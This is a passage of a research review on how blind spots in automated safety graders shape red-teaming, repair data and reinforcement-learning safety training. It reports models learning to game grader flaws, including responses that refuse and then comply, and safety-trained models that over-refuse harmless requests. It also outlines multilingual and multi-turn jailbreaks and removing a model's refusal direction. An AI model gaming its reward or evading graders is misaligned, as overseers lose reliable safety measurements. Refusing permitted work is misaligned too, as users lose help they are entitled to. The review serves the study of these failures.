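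Noumi and colleagues recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate outcome. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, does something similar. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, when Inspect can't extract a verdict from the grader's output, it marks the sample "unscored", leaves it out of the average and reports the number of unscored samples. Leaving attempts out doesn't remove the bias by itself. In the invented example, it would give 63 successes out of 925 scored attempts, or 6.8%. But people would at least know from the count of 75 unscored attempts that something was missing and where to look.

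The label also affects who reads the transcript. DefectDojo, a tool that security teams use to track weaknesses, can import PyRIT's results. It leaves out attacks logged as failures, treating them as tests the target passed, but imports "undetermined" attacks with a low severity rating and a note that a person needs to read the conversation. A harmful response wrongly logged as a failed attack therefore never enters that team's queue.

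### Which failures the repair data include

ARES sorts the failures it finds into three types, and the type determines what it repairs.

| Type | Tested model's answer | Reward model's score for harmful text | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Too high | Reward model |
| B | Harmful | Low, as it should be | Tested model |
| C | Harmful | Too high | Both |

If the grader misses a type B failure, where only the tested model failed, ARES records no failure and leaves the prompt out of the repair entirely. If it misses a type C failure, where the reward model failed too, the tested model appears to have answered safely, so the case looks like type A. ARES can still use the prompt to help repair the reward model, but doesn't use it to retrain the tested model.

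Liang and colleagues respond to the worry about circularity by arguing that ARES separates discovery from repair. Unlike in some other systems, the grader does not supply the training reward. ARES first retrains the reward model on pairs of safe and harmful answers, then trains the tested model to earn high scores from the repaired reward model.

This is a partial answer. The repaired reward model can penalise harmful answers that the grader would have passed, and it improved on prompts outside its training data. On one set of adversarial prompts in the benchmark RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. But the grader still helps determine which failures enter the repair data. Liang and colleagues also use their grader to calculate the final safety rates, so a separate reward model doesn't make the measurement independent.

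Three security researchers checked the grader on 100 prompts and responses drawn at random from the discovery phase, labelling each response safe or unsafe. They agreed with every score of 0 and with 96% of the higher scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another developer, agreed with 98% of the safe labels and 97% of the unsafe ones.

Unlike many such checks, this one included responses that the grader had passed, so it is good evidence that the grader did not miss a large share of the harm in ARES's own data. It can't rule out a small blind spot. If the grader passed about 36 of the 100 responses (by scoring them 0), as the overall discovery rate would suggest, finding no misses among them is still compatible with up to 8% of passed responses being harmful. The sample also included no long conversations, and it came from a search that favoured tactics the grader had already counted as successful,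 so it would have contained few tactics whose harm the grader missed.

Before the repair, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired model, 4.3% did. These figures count only the failures ARES can detect, so the fall in all failures may be different. The researchers describe the remaining detected failures as more ambiguous, often involving complex reasoning, and argue that removing them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. They also acknowledge that the grader may overlook novel or subtle harms and that its abilities limit what ARES can achieve.

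### How a small lead can take over the search

Research on police patrols helps explain why a search that follows its successes can end up in one place. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues represent two districts by red and black balls in an urn. Each day, the police draw a ball, visit the district it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. They discover no crime in the district they did not visit, so they add no ball for it.

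Suppose a visit to district A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to district B an 11% chance. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to A about 48% of the time. But the police can only add a ball for the district they visited, so the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10 × *n*A / (0.10 × *n*A + 0.11 × *n*B)

where *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of balls for each district. If the urn starts with equal numbers, B gains about 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. That makes the police more likely to visit B, which increases its lead further. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

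If the crime rates are equal, the patrols settle on a random split whose average is the starting split. This suggests that a search of this kind that starts with mostly English prompts would tend to stay mostly English, even if the model failed equally often and the grader worked equally well in every language.

A blind spot would make the search lopsided much faster than a one-point difference in crime rates. In red-teaming, the crime rate corresponds to the rate of counted failures, which is the true failure rate times the grader's recall. Suppose a model fails on 20% of attempts in two groups of transcripts, and the grader's recall is 0.85 in one and 0.10 in the other. The search then counts failures on 17% and 2% of attempts. If both groups start with the same number of balls and chance is ignored, the high-recall group has nine times as many balls as the low-recall group by the time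 the low-recall group's number of balls has grown by a third. With rates of 11% and 10%, the smaller group's number of balls would have to grow more than three billion times before the split reached nine to one. The proof about the long run therefore matters little for small differences in a short search, but a severe blind spot could affect even a short search.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software should discard 90% of the crimes that police discover there, and only 10% of those discovered in the other. The urn then learns the true ratio of crime rates. This would not be enough for red-teaming, because it assumes that police discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. With the grader above, the corrected search would learn the ratio of counted failures, 17 to 2, and would give the blind spot about 11% of its attempts instead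 of half.

Outside reports can keep a search from abandoning a blind spot. In the urn model, these reports come from residents, who report crimes whether or not the police visit. When reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the district with the 10% crime rate gets 46% of patrols, close to its fair share. In the red-teaming example, if users report failures at the true rate and their reports carry equal weight, the blind spot gets about 41% of attempts. If reports carry only 5% of the weight, it gets about 7%. Real reports are likely to be uneven, since users can only report harms they notice and know how to report.

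ARES also differs from the urn, where one district takes over, because its cap on weights prevents any single tactic from taking over its category. But the cap doesn't reserve any attempts for tactics that never score. In the earlier example with twenty tactics, the ten detected ones crowd out the others without any of the ten reaching a weight of 0.15.

Crime rates are also fixed in the urn model, whereas red-teaming is meant to change a model's failure rates. Once a repair works, the tactics that used to succeed stop earning extra weight, so a new round of searching is less likely to return to them and can move on to other weaknesses that the grader detects. Tactics in the blind spot still earn no extra weight, so the repair does not steer the search toward them.

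## What happens when the grader is itself the training reward?

If a grader only chooses which failures to repair, the harmful responses it misses go unrepaired. Using its score as the training reward could be worse, because the model then earns full reward for every harmful response the grader labels safe. ReSI's reinforcement learning uses a grader's score as the reward, and so does *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), which gives an answer to a harmful prompt 1.5 points if Qwen3Guard labels it safe and none if Qwen3Guard labels it unsafe.

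### How a miss becomes a reward

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the scores are. Training then makes the model more likely to write the responses that scored above average and less likely to write the others.

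Suppose a model writes eight responses to a harmful request. Five are refusals, two are harmful responses that the grader detects, and one is a harmful response that it misses. If the reward is 1 for a safe label and 0 for a harmful one, the average is 0.75. The refusals and the missed response are all about half a standard deviation above average, so training reinforces the missed response as much as it reinforces each refusal. Once the model stops writing the two detected responses, all eight get a 1, and training can no longer reduce the missed response because the rewards don't differ.

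What this does over a whole training run depends on whether the misses follow a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when errors are random. They wrote about wrong answers to coding problems, but the same mathematics applies to harmful responses. If *p* is the probability of a harmful response to a prompt, it changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

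where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *J* is the grader's recall minus its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses that it flags). Harm shrinks whenever *J* is above zero. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% everywhere, while recall is 0.85 on one group of prompts and 0.10 on another. *J* is then 0.83 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. Harm falls in both, but late in training about ten times as much remains in the second group.

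Coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also suggest that training tolerates random grading errors. The best average test score was 0.89 when the grader accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of correct ones, and 0.87 when both error rates were 30%.

A blind spot is a systematic error, though, so a model may learn what gets past the grader. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checking program altered to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. This could happen even if the program accepted very few wrong answers at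 the start. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Most of those studies used mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

In safety training, these two kinds of error suggest two possible outcomes. One is concentration, where the remaining harm shrinks but a growing share of it lies in the grader's blind spot. The other is escape, where the amount of harm inside the blind spot grows.

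### Measuring concentration and escape

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested which of the two occurs. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards from Jev, a commercial grader that returns a probability instead of text. If Jev gives a response a 0.03 probability of being harmful, the reward is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. In each of a run's 300 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests, and the rest were ordinary instructions or harmless requests that might look suspicious.

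Graders of this kind often use a confidence gate, which sends only doubtful cases to a stronger, more expensive grader. Lee and colleagues set Jev's gate at 0.93, so Jev passes a response as safe if it puts the probability of harm at 0.07 or less, flags it at 0.93 or more, and sends on anything in between. A harmful response that Jev confidently passes never reaches the stronger grader. Before any training, they found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Raising the gate to 0.99 would have cut these misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but Jev would then have sent on 63% of all responses.

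To follow harm during training, they had two other graders label the responses, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Neither affected the reward. Lee and colleagues then calculated two measures:

- The *share* of harm that passes is the number of responses that a reference grader labels harmful and Jev confidently passes, divided by all responses that the reference grader labels harmful.
- The *amount* of passed harm is the same number divided by all responses to harmful prompts.

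In the main run on Llama, Qwen3Guard labelled about 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev passed about 15 of those. From step 150 onwards, Qwen3Guard labelled about 30 of every 1,000 as harmful, and Jev passed about 5 of those. The harmful responses that Jev passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. Their share of the harmful responses rose from 14% to 18%, because the number that Jev caught fell even faster.

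The table gives counts per 1,000 responses to harmful prompts for four Llama runs, as labelled by Qwen3Guard. Each entry compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward from Jev | All harmful responses | Harmful responses passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 103 → 30 | 14.8 → 5.4 | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, second run | 139 → 40 | 17.4 → 13.0 | 13% → 32% |
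| Yes/no, first run | 171 → 165 | 24.1 → 39.3 | 14% → 24% |
| Yes/no, second run | 195 → 124 | 20.0 → 37.4 | 10% → 30% |

The two probability runs differed only in their random seed, yet concentration was mild in the first and strong in the second. Passed harm fell by 64% and detected harm by 72% in the first run, compared with 25% and 78% in the second.

Lee and colleagues ran 11 versions of training with Jev's probability as the reward, across both models and several settings. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, although four of the drops were small enough to be chance, and the share rose in nine. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the amount fell in 10. Most of the evidence from the probability reward therefore points to concentration, and no run showed a statistically significant escape.

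The strictest version of the hypothesis, that missed failures stay as they are, did not hold in these runs. The form of the reward may partly explain this. A harmful response that Jev passes can still score slightly lower than a refusal, perhaps 0.94 against 0.99. If the other seven responses in the group are all refusals at 0.99, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the gap. The missed response ends up about two and a half standard deviations below average, as it would if it had scored 0. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and training on detected harm may also have made the model safer more generally.

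The safer models were also less useful. All the Llama checkpoints trained on the probability reward alone lost to the original model in comparisons of their answers to ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 18% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before training, and 48% in one run and 77% in the other afterward. Adding a reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts removed most of the loss in helpfulness, and Llama then did slightly better than the original model.

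Alibaba's developers ran into the same problem when they trained a model with their own grader. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a model rewarded only by the grader got near-perfect safety scores by refusing extremely often. With a mixed reward that also penalised needless refusals, the safety score rose from about 60 to over 97.

### A yes/no reward from the same grader

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with a cruder version of Jev's score. A response earned 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This time, passed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both increases were statistically significant, and passed harm also rose in both runs when measured with gpt-oss-120b. In the second run, passed harm nearly doubled while total harm fell by more than a third, so anyone tracking only the total would have seen steady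 improvement.

A standard benchmark would not have revealed the escape either. With the reward that led to escape, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% in one run and 16.7% in the other. With the probability reward, which did not lead to escape, it fell to 4.0% and 15.3%, so the benchmark results were almost the same in the second pair of runs.

A yes/no reward removes the small score differences that could discourage harmful responses that the grader misses. A refusal earns the same reward as a harmful response that Jev rates 49% likely to be harmful. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses received the same score under the yes/no reward, which left the model nothing to learn from in those groups. The figure was 70% to 75% under the probability reward. When yes/no scores did differ, the gap was much wider, which could make each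 update larger.

The evidence for escape is narrower than the evidence for concentration. Lee and colleagues used the yes/no version of Jev only on Llama. When they used yes/no verdicts from another grader, GPT-4o mini, passed harm rose on Llama by amounts that could be chance and fell slightly on Qwen2.5-7B. The significant rise on Llama with Jev was confined to medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, so the model may have learned something quite specific about health questions from the yes/no reward. But they made this split after seeing the results, the first 50 steps contained fewer than 60 such prompts per run, and gpt-oss-120b's grades showed no significant rise on them.

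### Responses that refuse and then comply

To see whether the result depended on Jev, Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the open grader WildGuard instead, again using its probability as the reward. Passed harm barely changed according to labels from one reference grader, Qwen3Guard. According to labels from the other, gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other run.

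Most of the responses behind the rise were partial compliance, opening with a refusal and then supplying what the user had asked for. This suggests that a model can learn to produce this kind of miss when a grader rewards it. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 late responses of this type unsafe. If it had been the only reference grader, the possible escape would have gone unnoticed.

Nobody checked these responses by hand, so gpt-oss-120b may have been too strict. However, results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with its own grader, also got worse after this training in both runs. But HarmBench results improved greatly, from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%.

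The disagreement also matters for Alibaba's safety score of over 97. The developers used Qwen3Guard for the reward and WildGuard to measure safety, which is better than using one grader for both. But in Lee and colleagues' runs, WildGuard rewarded responses that refused first and then complied, and Qwen3Guard rarely labelled them unsafe. Some of the responses behind Alibaba's score could therefore follow this pattern without either grader flagging them.

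### What people thought of the passed responses

All these measurements rely on the reference graders being right, so two people read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. These included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. Under the final human labels, only 13.3% of these 60 were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 5.0% to 23.3%.

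Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated passed harm, by a factor of seven to nine according to Lee and colleagues. Late in these two runs, its labels put passed harm at about 1% of responses to harmful prompts. If roughly one in nine of those responses was harmful, as the human labels for the clearly "unsafe" ones suggest, the true figure was closer to 0.1%. The human labelers also found two harmful responses that both graders had labeled safe. Allowing for how common such responses are, this would add about another 0.1%, which neither measure of passed harm can include. Each of these estimates rests on just two harmful responses.

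The two readers often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, and the final label usually followed one designated reader. If a harmful label from either reader had been enough, 33.3% of the 60 responses would have counted as harmful, but the readers never both called a response harmful when Jev had confidently passed it. Some of this apparent blind spot may therefore be borderline cases. The audit also covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that harmful responses were passed less often as training went on.

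Jev confidently passed ten responses that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the stronger grader behind the gate, caught none of them. Two much more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, the same one. Where Jev was uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses, although it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. So it could recognise harm in these transcripts, but it mostly missed the harm that Jev missed. A gate can't fix misses that graders share, and these misses also make combining graders less useful. But ten responses are very few, and the two people never agreed that any of them was harmful, so passing them may sometimes have been reasonable.

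Lee and colleagues trained only small models, with prompts that called for a single response. Larger models might exploit a faulty reward less often, or be better at it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer questions about images or refuse them. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model judged that 42.6% of the smallest model's answers exploited this reward, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's. Even so, more than half of the largest model's answers were worse than before the training. Larger models can therefore still exploit a bad reward, but because the main failure was refusing harmless questions, the result doesn't show that they learn to hide harm from a grader.

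### When a miss earns more than a refusal

In Lee and colleagues' runs, the model could always get nearly full reward for a harmful prompt by refusing, so it had little to gain from finding harmful answers that Jev would pass. Experiments in mathematics suggest that the size of that gain matters a great deal.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with graders that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". To predict which flaw the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it already produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the grader accepted that kind. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. In only six of those runs did the model first exploit the flaw that the grader accepted most often. The model almost never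 wrote worthless answers on its own, so the researchers had to add them to its earlier training to get any exploitation.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Honest attempts at these seldom earned a reward, so a worthless answer that the grader accepted received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would have on an easy problem. Harmful prompts in safety training are more like the easy problems, because the model can always refuse and usually earns full reward for doing so. This may be why harmful responses that the grader passed did not become dominant in any of Lee and colleagues' runs, even with the yes/no reward.

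Errors that a grader misses can also persist without becoming more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write code and rewarded them for passing a weak set of tests that always accepted certain wrong programs. Over 400 steps, the proportion of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The models had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before training. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the models did about as well on new problems as models trained with much stricter tests. Zhang used written rules to check all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from one family and found that about half contained real bugs. The rest had failed the stricter tests for other reasons, much as the human readers rejected most of Qwen3Guard's flags.

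*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school mathematics, using another model's verdict as the reward. The models learned to satisfy the grader without improving much. The grader's acceptance rate rose in all 11 set-ups where it was recorded, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 set-ups. Training with the correct answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points for one model and 2 for another, so faulty grading is only part of the reason the gains were small. More accurate graders were generally fooled less.

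The comparison with easy problems breaks down if the reward also pays for helpful answers to harmful prompts. OpenAI used such a reward for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one grader gives each response a safety score *s* from 0 to 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A response that the safety grader identifies as a serious violation gets *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. But if the grader misses a harmful response and gives it *s* = 1, a helpfulness score of *h* = 0.9 would earn it 0.9. A refusal that offers some safe alternatives might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 and earn only 0.6, so training would favour the harmful response. The scores in this example are invented. OpenAI's design reduces the gap by giving high helpfulness scores to refusals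 that include an explanation and suggest useful alternatives.

Lee and colleagues did not test this situation, because their helpfulness reward applied only to harmless prompts. OpenAI's own comparison is partly reassuring. Using graders and human reviewers, Yuan and colleagues found that training with this reward made responses safer on requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. On plainly malicious requests, safety was about the same as with the older method of training models to refuse, and the remaining failures were less severe. But these are averages, and Llama's results with the yes/no reward show that averages can improve while the harm that a grader passes increases.

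OpenAI has kept changing its reward graders since then. It lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where it made alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra.

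## Do fixes for detected failures also repair the undetected ones?

If fixing the failures a grader detects also greatly reduces the ones it misses, its blind spots do much less damage to the finished model than the hypothesis predicts. In Lee and colleagues' runs with Jev's probability as the reward, the harm that Jev missed mostly fell along with the harm it caught, which is a first sign of this spillover.

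Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who trained a model on one kind of text, often English, and tested it on another. They didn't use a faulty grader to choose the training data, so their results don't test the whole hypothesis. But the results show whether training on short English examples can change a model's behavior in other languages or in long conversations, and the case for spillover depends on that.

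### Less toxic text in 17 languages

The clearest success is with toxic language, such as threats and slurs. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models to prefer the non-toxic of two continuations for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then had the models continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

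| Model | Parameters adjusted in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, which the researchers put down to how few of their parameters the training could adjust.

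To find out why English training also worked in other languages, researchers looked at individual neurons, small units inside the network that respond to patterns in the text and make certain words more likely. The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in different languages, and each made toxic words more likely in several languages. English training made these neurons less active, which reduced toxic output in the other languages too. The training probably didn't erase the ability to produce toxic text, since earlier research had found that models trained this way keep that ability but learn to suppress it.

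In mGPT, the improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li, Yong and Bach suggest that the model had seen less text in these languages, so its internal representations of them match those of English less closely. They could also use how well a model matched English sentences to their translations to predict how much a language would benefit.

The researchers chose the 17 languages because Perspective API, the tool they used to score toxicity, supports them, so the study can't show what happens in languages the tool doesn't cover. Many of those languages have little digital text, so graders are likely to be weak in them, and the researchers' explanation predicts less spillover there.

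The task also differs from most safety training because the models only continued a text and had no request to refuse. Li, Yong and Bach point out that earlier studies found only limited transfer between languages when models learned to refuse malicious instructions.

### One mechanism for refusing

Refusals do have something in common across languages, however. As a model reads a prompt, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these states over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called the refusal direction. If *r* is this direction scaled to length 1 and *x* is the model's state, then

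*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r* · *x*)

is the same state with everything along that direction removed. A model that runs on *x*′ mostly stops refusing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models answered harmful prompts in 14 languages. The models complied far more often in all 14. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. A single mechanism therefore seems to produce refusals across languages, so English training that strengthens it should also help in other languages.

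Yet the same models, when unmodified, refused harmful prompts at very different rates across languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The figures for Gemma-2-9B were 0.4%, 7.9% and 56.6%. Wang and colleagues found that the models often fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English, so the shared mechanism receives too weak a signal. An English fix could make refusals more robust without improving the model's ability to detect harmful prompts in Yoruba.

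Wang and colleagues selected the direction by its effect on the first word of the response, such as "Sorry". A partially compliant response that refuses and then complies already has the right first word, so strengthening this mechanism may do little to fix the rest. They also translated the responses into English and had WildGuard label them, and in Lee and colleagues' runs WildGuard rewarded responses that refused and then complied.

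### Safety as a shared ability

Statistics from commercial models also suggest that safety in different languages has a common source. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each. They analysed the 1.9 million responses with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate how able the students are from how hard the questions are. In a slightly simplified notation, the probability of a safe response is

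P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket contains the model's general safety ability, θ, and an adjustment for how it does in a particular language, δ. The second contains the difficulty of the prompt in English, β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, γ, and the extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that language, τ. The factor α measures how sharply a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

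Suppose a model has θ = 2 and α = 1. If an English prompt has difficulty 0, the model responds safely 88% of the time. If the same prompt has τ = 2 in another language, and the other language terms are zero, it responds safely 50% of the time. Training that raises θ to 3 would cut unsafe responses from 12% to 5% in English and from 50% to 27% in the other language, which is substantial spillover but still leaves a gap. But English training might improve only English responses. In that case, θ would still rise to 3, but δ for the other language would fall to −1 and cancel the gain.

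Zhang, Patel and colleagues didn't train any models, so they can't tell which of these would happen. But in their data, a model that is safe on one kind of harm tends to be safe on others. The strongest common factor accounted for about seven times as much of the variation as the next one. In a second set of prompts, the ratio was only 3.3, just above the researchers' cut-off of 3. Their predictions for a language they had left out of the analysis scored 0.875 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

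In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, the model failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A grader that missed harm in Bengali would produce the same pattern, so the researchers read 300 prompts and responses from configurations that did worst in English. Their reading supported the labels, since the English responses complied in detail while the matching responses in low-resource languages were short refusals.

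In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder for the models than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest gaps in difficulty more often concerned physical matters, such as theft and weapons. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although a few severe mistranslations caused some of the largest. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Generic English training may not close these gaps, because they are specific to particular combinations of topic and language.

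### Teaching a model the rules

Spillover might also come from reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching some of the company's models the text of its safety policies. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful and shows it a prompt along with the relevant policy. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the remaining prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

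In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple cipher. The model decodes it in its reasoning, recognises what the user wants, finds the relevant rule and refuses. A model that can do this reliably may also be able to handle a request in another language, or one set in a novel, without having seen a similar attack in training. OpenAI reports strong generalisation to safety situations unlike those in the training data, but its announcement gives no figures for this.

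The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that the test attacks were designed against models without deliberative alignment, and he expects new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. A grader's blind spots could also still matter, because OpenAI uses a reward model that can read the policies both to filter the training examples and to supply the reward. If this reward model misses some kind of partial compliance, the model being trained may learn to stop reasoning once it reaches that point. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model they started from. That would be consistent with safety training suppressing harmful behaviour without erasing it.

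OpenAI has had less success with alignment midtraining, which trains a model on documents about well-behaved AI at an intermediate stage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that this affected behaviour in tests close to the training material. In ordinary chat tests, documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI led to similar scores, and in tests where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a difference. These are early results for one method and don't contradict the claims about deliberative alignment, but they show an effect fading as the tests become less like the training data.

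The effects of bad training can also spread. In another post on its alignment blog, OpenAI notes that models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes behave badly in unrelated settings. Rewarding harmful responses that a grader misses could in principle have a similar effect, though Lee and colleagues saw no sign of harm spreading that widely in their runs.

### From single messages to conversations

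The evidence against spillover is strongest for long conversations. By 2024, several defences had brought the success rate of automated attacks close to zero. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these defences, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, against experienced human attackers. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful goals, and each person had 30 minutes and no limit on messages. Other people and GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

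People succeeded on 70.4% of the goals against Cygnet, a defended model from Gray Swan, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for all the automated attacks they tried. On the other three defences, people's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. About 92% of the successful attempts took more than one turn.

Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly, especially for Cygnet, whose automated results came from its developers' own tests. Unlike the programs, the human attackers could hold a conversation and change their approach when something failed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It does show that robustness to single messages is a poor guide to robustness in conversation. Cygnet withstood automated attacks better than one of the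 other defences did, but it withstood human attacks less well.

The 0% wasn't a grading error, because the original tests didn't include these attacks. But it is relevant to whether fixes spill over. If resistance to single-message attacks carried over to conversations, the models should have been protected there too.

Later commercial models have also given harmful responses to many of these conversations. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, replayed 55 of them in English on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Between 52.7% and 83.6% led to a harmful response, depending on the model. All 55 had already worked against a defended model, so high rates are not surprising, and newer models may do better. People labelled all the responses, so the result doesn't depend on an automated grader's recall.

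### Plain translation and better translation

Marx and Dunaiski mainly studied four African languages: Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They first translated 47 harmful single-turn prompts into each. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model that gave harmful responses to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Across all models, the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

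Onuoha and colleagues compare Marx and Dunaiski's retest with the 83% measured in Swahili in 2023, but the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The older figure comes from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which reports two tests. In the first, ChatGPT was given harmful prompts in other languages, and an average of 14.92% of its responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe, compared with 0.63% in English. The rates reached 80% or more only in the second test, which added a well-known jailbreak instruction in English. Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn test used translation alone, so the fair starting point is about 15%.

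It is also unclear whether spillover caused the improvement. Developers may have trained their models directly on these languages, or on Deng and colleagues' prompts, which have been public since 2023. Yong and colleagues found few published reports that mention multilingual safety training, but developers could have done it without reporting it.

Marx and Dunaiski then tested the multi-turn conversations in translation. They replayed machine-translated versions automatically, and separately asked native speakers to correct the first message and continue the conversation with three of the models. The table shows the share of conversations that produced a harmful response.

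| Language | Automatic replay | Native speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
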